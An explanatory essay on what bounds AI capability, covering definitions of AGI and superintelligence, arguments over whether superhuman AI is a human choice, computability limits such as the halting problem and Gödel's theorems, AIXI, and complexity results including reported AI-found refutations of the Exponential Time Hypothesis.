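# Physical Limits and Human Choice as Bounds on the Capability of AI

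## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that people need to think to do, such as translating, planning or proving theorems. Most current systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that a training procedure gradually adjusts until the system scores well on its tasks. AI programs have beaten the best human players at Go, chess and poker, and several of the world's largest companies now aim to build machines that match or exceed people at nearly all mental work.

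How capable such machines can become depends partly on logic and physics, which make some feats impossible for any machine, and partly on people, who decide what to fund, research and forbid. If the limits set by logic and physics are only a little above human ability, human decisions matter less in the long run, because progress will soon reach those limits and stop. If they are far above it, practical obstacles and human decisions determine where progress stops.

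### Four meanings of "cannot"

"AI cannot do X" can mean any of four things. X may be logically impossible, meaning that a machine that did X would produce a contradiction. For example, no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop, and better hardware will not help. X may instead be physically impossible, meaning that it involves no contradiction but would break a law of nature, as a signal faster than light would. Logic and physics set outer bounds, which are limits that no engineering can overcome.

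The claim that X is out of practical reach is weaker. It means that we lack the money, data, energy, time or knowledge for X, though further work might supply it. For example, no robot yet stitches the sleeves onto a T-shirt well (Dettmers, 2025, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*), but nobody thinks a law of nature prevents it. Finally, X may be within reach and still not exist because people choose not to build it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that such restraint fails in the end, but accepts that human cloning looks like a real case of it so far.

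These meanings are easy to confuse, as Dettmers's own essay shows. Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, correctly observes that computation is physical and that moving data farther across a chip takes more resources. He then argues that GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, reached their best performance for the price around 2018, that each equal step of progress needs exponentially more resources, and that further scaling will become "physically infeasible" within a year or two. Exponentially rising costs may well stop people from scaling further, but that depends on what they can afford, and no law of physics sets the point at which they must stop.

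The replies to Dettmers also concern practical limits. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the argument of Dan Fu, one of the company's vice-presidents, that large training runs often use only about 20 percent of the arithmetic their chips could perform. Together AI sells computing for AI and has an interest in that conclusion, though engineers can at least measure utilisation. Dettmers had also suggested that AI progress might be reaching a plateau, but results from the following year count against this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including an AI-built proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. Dettmers's account of the chips may still be right, but it did not enable him to predict when capability would level off.

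### Capability, AGI and superintelligence

Capability means which tasks a system can do, how well it does them, and how much time and computation it needs. In *The Singularity* (2010), an analysis of machines that design better machines, the philosopher David Chalmers also stipulated a definition of "intelligence" based on outputs. He reasoned that a machine with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious or understood anything. This definition sets aside the objections of John Searle and Ned Block, who held that a perfect imitation of a mind might still lack one.

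Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give the most explicit definitions of the levels of capability. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Existing models already outperform people at many things, so the first AGI would be superhuman in some respects from the start.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify, because each excels in a single domain. The DeepMind group imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because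 they could otherwise build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem, which would make the comparison meaningless. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies of one program working in parallel, so the definition does not require any one copy to be a genius. The group place AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that no computer can run, at the far end of the scale.

Other writers define AGI differently. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks, unaided, at or above the level of top experts, a range no single person can match. Dettmers thinks the definition should include physical work as well. A machine could therefore be AGI by the DeepMind definition but fall far short of Aguirre's, and people who agree on every fact about that machine may still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

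The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Aguirre estimated that training leading models in early 2025 took about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one such operation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do that many. His range spans one order of magnitude, which is a factor of ten.

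Raw FLOP counts don't account for better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute does, by multiplying the amount of computation by the efficiency with which algorithms use it. A laboratory that keeps the same chips but finds a method needing a third of the operations has tripled its effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective compute from three multipliers: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for algorithmic efficiency.

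1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year, which would compound to a factor of ten billion if it lasted a decade. The third factor is uncertain, and they also cite an estimate of 6 for it, which would double the product. Growth in effective compute is also different from growth in capability, and it is an open question how much capability a given increase in effective compute produces.

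### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms, the case for treating superhuman AI as a matter of choice runs as follows.

1. Thinking is a physical process, and machines can reproduce it.
2. Human ability is not the maximum.
3. Only logic and physics set outer bounds on capability, and these lie far above human ability.
4. Building systems far beyond human ability takes deliberate, costly and sustained work.
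5. Therefore, whether such systems exist is a human choice.

The advantage of numbering the steps, as Chalmers remarked of his own argument, is that one can see what an opponent has to deny.

Premise 1 is part physical and part mathematical. Chalmers gives two arguments for it. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine made of law-governed parts, and a close enough emulation of it would behave as people do. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it much faster. He grants that the second argument would fail if our intelligence had needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex to duplicate. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose pressed an older objection, that human thought goes beyond any algorithm. Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, and that if brains exploit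 some exotic physical process, engineers might exploit it too.

The most thorough current denial comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, who call AGI mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists and accept the first half of the premise. They reject the second, and with it an argument from the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the conjecture that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The argument has three steps:

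- The brain is a finite physical system.
- Its state changes according to physical law, which in quantum mechanics means through the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the system's energy and ħ is a constant of nature.
- By the principle, then, a universal quantum computer could simulate the brain as precisely as one likes.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is unproven. They argue that the simulation would need H and the exact starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect copy of one brain would reproduce one course of events without predicting an open world.

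The point about measurement is fair, but the limit it describes is practical. Nobody can get a model of the brain's dynamics, though the two authors say they do not claim those dynamics would be uncomputable once known. The point also applies only to building AI by copying a brain, and evolution produced the brain without equations for it.

Their case against machine learning also rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal odds. Across many players the average gain is 5 percent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. Yet a single player who keeps going loses about 5 percent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. They argue that human life is entirely non-ergodic, so past data never represent the situations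 a machine will face, and excellent test scores guarantee nothing about later performance. That may be true, but the absence of a guarantee is much weaker than a proof of failure, and people also have to act in an open world after learning from one unrepeatable past.

A formal proof can be tested by checking its mathematics. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof fails because it covers learning from arbitrary data and doesn't show that human behaviour is as hard to learn.

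Premise 2 is empirical, and comparisons between machines and people test it one task at a time. Machines have already surpassed people at Go. For ability in general, Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near the human level is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because programs can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in memory, and copy themselves exactly, including their experience. Dettmers argues the opposite from biology, on the grounds that a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her gut could not supply larger ones. If he is right, that limit applies to brains that live on digested food, but not to data centres, which run on electricity.

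The writer Kevin Kelly raises an objection that is harder to answer. He argues on his website, The Technium, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. This weakens arguments that treat intelligence as a single quantity, but it matters less for a definition based on tasks, because a system can outperform experts at chemistry, law and nearly everything else without a common scale for combining the results. Kelly's point does suggest that progress may be uneven, with machines far ahead of people at one task and behind at the next.

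Mathematical proofs can test the part of Premise 3 that concerns logic, and derivations from physical law can test the part that concerns nature. No one disputes that outer bounds exist, but the claim that they lie "far above human ability" needs engineering estimates of the distance. It also cannot hold for every task, because a careful child can already play perfect noughts and crosses, and no superintelligence will do better. The bounds also do not settle the questions that people most want answered. Genewein and colleagues concede that the known limits do not show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

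Premise 4 is also empirical and can be checked against budgets and records of chip use. Aguirre estimates that the present effort costs tens of times as much as the Manhattan Project and several times as much as the Apollo programme, which took about 250 billion dollars in 2020 money. Spending on that scale is deliberate. The premise may not stay true, though. By a conservative estimate from Genewein and colleagues, the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 250,000 dollars in six years and just under 1,000 in ten. Training the first system of its kind may remain a vast undertaking while later imitations become affordable to many more people, all of whom would have to hold back.

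### The disputed last step

Step 5 is political, and people who accept the first four premises can still disagree about it. Those premises leave open whether superhuman AI, though possible, is avoidable or in practice unstoppable. They show that it will exist only if somebody chooses to build it. Preventing it requires everybody able to build it to choose not to, and to keep making that choice.

Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. People might, for example, judge superintelligence a bad thing and stop the research. He thought nothing internal to AI excludes that, although other evidence might show how likely it is. Barnett and colleagues, of the company Mechanize, believe that economic incentives make full automation inevitable, while Aguirre believes that governments can and should prevent superhuman AI. Genewein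 and colleagues take neither side. They list deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks, along with shortages of data and energy, and note that economic and military competition may override it.

No theorem can settle the last step. Guerzhoy rejects a proof that AGI is out of reach, but agrees with those who proposed it that there is no proof of its inevitability either. Belief in inevitability still has effects. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of United States Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often described AI's development as unavoidable and inferred that laws to limit it were neither possible nor desirable. Senator Richard Blumenthal used the same reasoning to conclude that a pause was unfeasible. If enough legislators believe this, no pause will happen, even if the incentives would have allowed one. The last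 step can be tested by looking at how states and companies have behaved when a technology was valuable and within reach, and some of them wanted to stop it.

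## Proofs about what no machine can compute

In 1936, when a "computer" was a clerk who worked out figures by rote, the British mathematician Alan Turing asked what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists the assumptions Turing made about such a clerk. The clerk can work on a paper tape divided into squares, recognises only finitely many symbols, sees a limited stretch of tape at once and alters one square at a time. The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's current state of mind, of which there are finitely many.

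A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". It stops when no rule applies. Given enough time, it can compute anything that a data centre can. A table of rules is itself a string of symbols, so one machine can read another's table from its own tape and simulate that machine. The impossibility proofs depend on the fact that a program can therefore take programs as input, including its own text.

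### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A general halting tester, which could reliably tell whether any given program finishes, would be very valuable. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would run forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true, so a halting tester would settle the conjecture. No general tester exists, and the proof starts by assuming that one does.

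1. Suppose a program H takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given a program p, D first runs H to find out what p does when its input is its own text.
3. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops at once.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way.
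5. This contradicts the first step, so H cannot exist.

The proof doesn't depend on H's speed, memory or design, so it also covers neural networks. It rules out a single program that can correctly tell whether any given program halts. People and machines can still settle particular cases, and often do. Running a program for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but will never show that it runs forever.

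### Gödel's theorems and the Church–Turing thesis

The logician Kurt Gödel had already found a related limit on proof in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so exact that a machine can check every step, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives his first theorem, which is that any consistent formal system F with a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove or disprove some statements in its own language. Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

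His second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) sketches the reason. F can reproduce the argument just given and prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, which it cannot do.

Incompleteness also follows from the halting problem. If a formal system proved only truths, and proved or disproved every statement of the form "program p halts on input x", a machine could decide halting by listing the system's proofs until it found the answer, which no machine can do.

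These are theorems about Turing machines and formal systems. Extending them to everything anyone could calculate requires a further claim, the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every effective method, meaning any finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, in finitely many steps and without insight. Nobody can prove the thesis in the ordinary way, because "effective method" is an informal idea and a proof needs exact definitions. Church presented the thesis as a definition. Emil Post, another logician, objected that it was a working hypothesis, and that calling it a definition hid the need to keep checking it.

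The evidence supports the Church-Turing thesis. A Turing machine can compute every effectively calculable function examined so far, and half a dozen very different exact definitions of calculation all cover the same functions. Gödel thought Church's version of the thesis "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis.

The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can compute by following rules. A bolder conjecture is that no physical process, including those in the brain, can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Genewein and colleagues describe this conjecture as widely accepted but disputed, and name Roger Penrose as one of its critics.

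### Do mathematicians escape?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds are not subject to Gödel's limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his reasoning.

1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind is a machine M.
2. The arithmetical statements that M can produce are the theorems of some formal system S.
3. S does not prove its own Gödel sentence, so M cannot produce it.
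4. The mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that M cannot, and is not M.

Adding the missing sentence to M does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

The standard reply disputes step 4. Gödel proved only that the sentence is true *if* S is consistent, and M can prove that conditional too. To drop the "if", the mathematician has to know that S is consistent. But if the mathematician's mind is S, then by the second theorem it cannot prove this. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the point to Lucas before the paper appeared. Lucas answered that our contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", which we correct when we notice them, and that we may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all. But that assumption could still be wrong. Mathematicians have proved ordinary arithmetic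 consistent by using principles from outside it, but nobody can use principles from outside their own mind to prove that it is consistent.

Another reply, from Paul Benacerraf, is that writing down the Gödel sentence of S requires a full specification of S, and a mind might be a machine too complicated to read its own specification. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it is true, so people seem to have blind spots of the same kind. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing had already suggested giving up on consistency. Gödel's theorem does not apply to a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them, as mathematicians do.

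Penrose, a physicist, revived the argument in two books. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) reports his conclusion that mathematicians do not find truths by any method they could know to be sound. They might still use a method they could not know to be sound, but Penrose thought this unlikely and looked to physics for something that no algorithm could imitate. He conjectured that consciousness arises from quantum processes in the brain. A Turing machine can simulate known quantum mechanics, however slowly, so his proposal needs new, incomputable physics, perhaps in the collapse of the wave function. The machine intelligence theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that there was no evidence that a Turing machine could not simulate the universe. If incomputable physics were found in the brain, Chalmers's answer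 would still apply, and engineers might build machines that use that physics.

*The Code of Mathematics* (2018) reports Gödel's more careful conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are true statements of arithmetic that humans can never prove. He favoured the first possibility but did not claim that his theorem established it. Most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by Lucas's and Penrose's arguments, though *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) notes that they disagree about where the mistake lies. Krajewski's *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* (2020) offers general theorems by which Lucas's method of outdoing machines would lead to inconsistency.

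Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would matter little for forecasts of AI. Lucas said he had shown that the mind is better than a given machine in one respect, not that it is "uniformly better". A machine could lack that one ability and still outperform every mathematician at the problems mathematicians work on. Gödel's theorem has not prevented AI from producing a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

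### A score for all possible tasks

Halting and incompleteness are about single tasks that no machine can do. Legg and Hutter tried to define the maximum for ability in general. In their framework an agent interacts with an environment in turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Chess, a maze or a conversation can all take this form. The agent's score is

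Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale that never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed universal Turing machine, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

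There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 write 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

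A toy example with three environments and invented complexities shows how the sum works. In the first environment, the agent guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads. In the second, it earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. In the third, it plays chess.

| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Reward of a chess program | Reward of a simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
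| Two coins | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternation | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The learner scores 0.5/8 + 0.9/16 ≈ 0.119, about 120 times as much, although it cannot play chess. The highest possible score in this world is about 0.126. No agent can score more than 0.5 on the coins, because the best guess, "one head", is right only half the time.

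### AIXI, the agent with the top score

AIXI is Hutter's mathematical definition of the agent that maximises this score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each one the weight 2^(−K). After every observation and reward, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis had assigned to what happened, and rescales the weights. It then works through all possible futures, averages the expected reward over the remaining hypotheses, and takes the action with the highest average. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it tries unfamiliar actions when the information is likely to increase later rewards.

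AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more expected reward on average over all computable environments with these weights, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and hands it over if the player says "yes". After a dozen rounds any intelligent player will say "yes" again, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had not seen the pattern might survive. AIXI's top score is also to be expected, because Legg and Hutter derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

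The halting problem explains why no computer can run AIXI. Finding K for an environment would require running every shorter program to see whether any gives the same description. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all. A computer can still run all short programs for a limited time and record the shortest that has worked so far. More time can only lower this estimate of K, so the estimated weight 2^(−K) rises towards its true value. Genewein and colleagues report algorithms that approach AIXI in this way and are certain to improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain. The score is just as hard to compute, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) approximates it to get a usable test.

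*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, when later rewards are discounted, computable agents can come as close as one likes to the maximum score, which is AIXI's. The proof uses a lookup table of AIXI's first k actions. If each step counts for 5 percent less than the one before, the first 90 steps carry more than 99 percent of the total weight. A table for those 90 steps, with only two possible observations at each, would have about 10^27 entries. Such a table exists mathematically, but the proof gives no way to find out what its entries are.

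### Objections to the ideal

Leike and Hutter raised the most damaging objection themselves, in the same paper: complexity depends on the reference machine, which determines the language in which programs are written. Suppose a different machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit to describe, the coins 4 and alternation 5. In the toy world, the chess program now scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.06, which reverses their ranking. For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little because changing it adds only a bounded number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts.

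Leike and Hutter take any computable way of behaving, however foolish, and construct a reference machine that makes AIXI stick to it. The machine gives nearly all the weight to a world that looks normal while the agent conforms but gives no further reward once it deviates. AIXI never deviates as long as conforming promises some reward, so it never learns that deviating would not end its rewards. One of their corollaries is titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid". Another shows that an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. Forcing AIXI to explore can free it from this trap, but it then has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a chosen machine.

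AIXI also cannot model a world that contains itself or another agent like it, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by making each hypothesis describe a whole universe that includes the agent. The embedded agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, which changes how it behaves towards agents like itself. When two identical agents must each choose to cooperate or defect, the standard game-theoretic choice is to defect, although both would gain if both cooperated. The embedded agent cooperates because it treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice.

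Agents that predict one another and themselves can run into the same contradiction as program D. One version of the theory avoids it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives the probability that a program will output 1, even if the program queries the same device. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and outputs the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be false. The oracle therefore answers at random with equal odds, which makes the probability exactly one half and avoids the contradiction. No computer can implement such an oracle. The choice of reference machine also remains arbitrary. Meulemans and colleagues warn that false fears like those in Leike and Hutter's example could be even harder for an embedded agent to escape.

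Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the whole approach is mistaken because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about a program's intelligence has no objective meaning on its own. He calls the error "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind from body. He instead treats mind, body and environment as one system, and defines learning as choosing, among the rules that fit the examples, the one that rules out the fewest other cases. From this he derives an upper bound on intelligence and concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than others have theorised.

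His diagnosis fits Leike and Hutter's results well, but his conclusion about safety goes beyond what he proves. His bound assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is itself a choice of weights. He also grants that no physical system can reach this bound. "More limited" here means more limited than a disembodied ideal, and his mathematics does not compare that limit with human ability.

Human ability does not appear in the halting proof or in Gödel's theorems. Unless Penrose is right about physics, these results apply to mathematicians as much as to machines. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would do on their intelligence score, and suspected that people might do no better than some existing learning algorithms. The score also cannot show that people are far below the maximum, because if human behaviour is computable, some choice of reference machine puts it near the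 top. These proofs set no limit near human level, but they assume unlimited time and energy, which no real machine has.

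## Proofs about what takes too long to compute

A program can be certain to finish and still be useless because it would take billions of years. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the number of steps a program needs grows with the size of its input, usually written n. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^3. It runs in exponential time if the number grows like 2^n, so that each extra item in the input doubles the number of steps. When n goes from 100 to 200, n^3 grows eightfold and 2^n grows by a factor of about 10^30.

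### P, NP and the worst case

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard it may be to find one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a Facebook employee who has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, which takes a moment. But nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every set of 300.

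The standard problem of this kind is 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a long list is met, where each condition can be met in any of three ways. A wedding planner might have the condition "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Cara stays away" and hundreds more about the same guests. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of other problems, including the Facebook problem, have the same property, so either all of them have fast programs or none does.

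The table shows how long a computer that does a billion steps a second would take. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2^n steps, and the best general method with a proven guarantee at these sizes takes about 1.307^n. Nobody has a polynomial-time method, so the n^3 row is hypothetical.

| Number of steps | 50 variables | 100 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
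| 1.307^n | 0.7 milliseconds | 7 minutes | 6 × 10^99 years |
| 2^n | 13 days | 4 × 10^13 years | 3 × 10^284 years |

The last two rows are worst-case figures, so they cover even the hardest formula of each size. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, and if they are right, every polynomial-time program fails on some 3-SAT formulas. Such a program might still succeed on all the formulas that anyone cares about. Fortnow points out that neural networks can work well in practice even if P ≠ NP, and that P = NP might be true only because of an algorithm too slow to use.

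A proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or machines. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, and asked how anyone could be so confident about what that research won't find.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

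Even if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT could have algorithms that take less than exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that it has none. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Since c could be tiny, ETH allows algorithms far faster than 1.307^n, such as one that takes 1.001^n steps. Under the strong version, SETH, any fixed saving in the exponent over trying every combination becomes impossible once the conditions are long enough.

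People believed such conjectures mainly because nobody had refuted them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists reasons, drafted two years earlier, to believe that P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed, which is "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". Similar beliefs had already turned out to be wrong. The Soviet mathematician Sergey Yablonski mistakenly claimed to have proved that brute force is unavoidable. According to *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* (2026), researchers have since improved on brute force for several classic problems, such as Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target.

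On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH, and Anthropic then released a refutation of its own. Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O hides a constant multiplier. It works for conditions of any fixed length, and SETH falls along with ETH. OpenAI put a slightly weaker version, which still refutes ETH, through the proof checker Lean. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an elementary one a month later.

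This refutes ETH because the exponent divided by n is log log n / √log n, which falls towards zero as n grows and so eventually drops below any positive c. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the ratio is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, 0.66 for 2^100 and 0.13 for 2^10,000.

This ratio falls far too slowly to be useful, though. The corresponding ratio for the 1.307^n method is 0.386, so even with a hidden constant of 1, the new algorithm would become faster than the old one only at about 2^560 variables, and the observable universe contains only around 2^266 atoms. The true constants are much worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that the crossover for general formulas comes at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and lowered this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) with a series of improvements. Better constants will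 not make the algorithm useful, because no algorithm built on the same grid scheme can have a crossover below about 2^6,000 variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat the 3-SAT programs that engineers already use.

The refutation matters more for theory, because researchers had derived hundreds of other limits from ETH and SETH. ETH implied that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time. SETH implied that the orthogonal vectors problem takes nearly n^2 steps once the lists involved are long enough. The problem is to decide whether some pair among n lists of zeros and ones never has a 1 in the same place. Both conclusions have lost that support, though Fortnow notes that they may still be true.

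At least one of these limits has turned out to be false. In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or remove at most k links so that a network splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Cao and Chen conjectured that some algorithm does this in less than exponential time in k. Other researchers then refuted the conjecture, assuming that ETH was true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives an algorithm of the kind they had ruled out.

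The speed-up does not extend to all of NP. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that it covers Vertex Cover (choosing the fewest points in a network that touch every link), but apparently not problems whose solution must form one connected piece. The natural way to express connectedness in 3-SAT takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the saving. Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem gain nothing, for much the same reason.

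*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old limits survive in a slightly weaker form if the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990, is true. In an equivalent version, this hypothesis rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithm is too slow to violate it. For example, ETH ruled out finding a round trip through every point of a flat network with n points in 2^(o(√n)) steps, where o(√n) means anything that grows more slowly than √n, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only 2^(n^(1/2−ε)). The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproven, and the paper lists weaker hypotheses to fall back on if it fails.

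### VP ≠ VNP and the value of a proof

In November 2026 Anthropic published a Lean-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This limit does not depend on any unproven conjecture. It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of n! products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. In the determinant, half of these products have a minus sign, which lets algorithms compute it in polynomial time. The best known methods for the permanent take roughly 2^n steps.

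Leslie Valiant asked in the 1970s whether polynomially many additions and multiplications could ever be enough for the permanent. The answer is no. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the new theorem shows that the permanent needs at least

2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

operations, where Ω again hides a constant. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but not by much. If the hidden constant were 1, a table with 1,000 rows and columns would need at least 3 million operations, about three for each entry, whereas the best known methods need around 2^1,000. The true cost could be anywhere in between.

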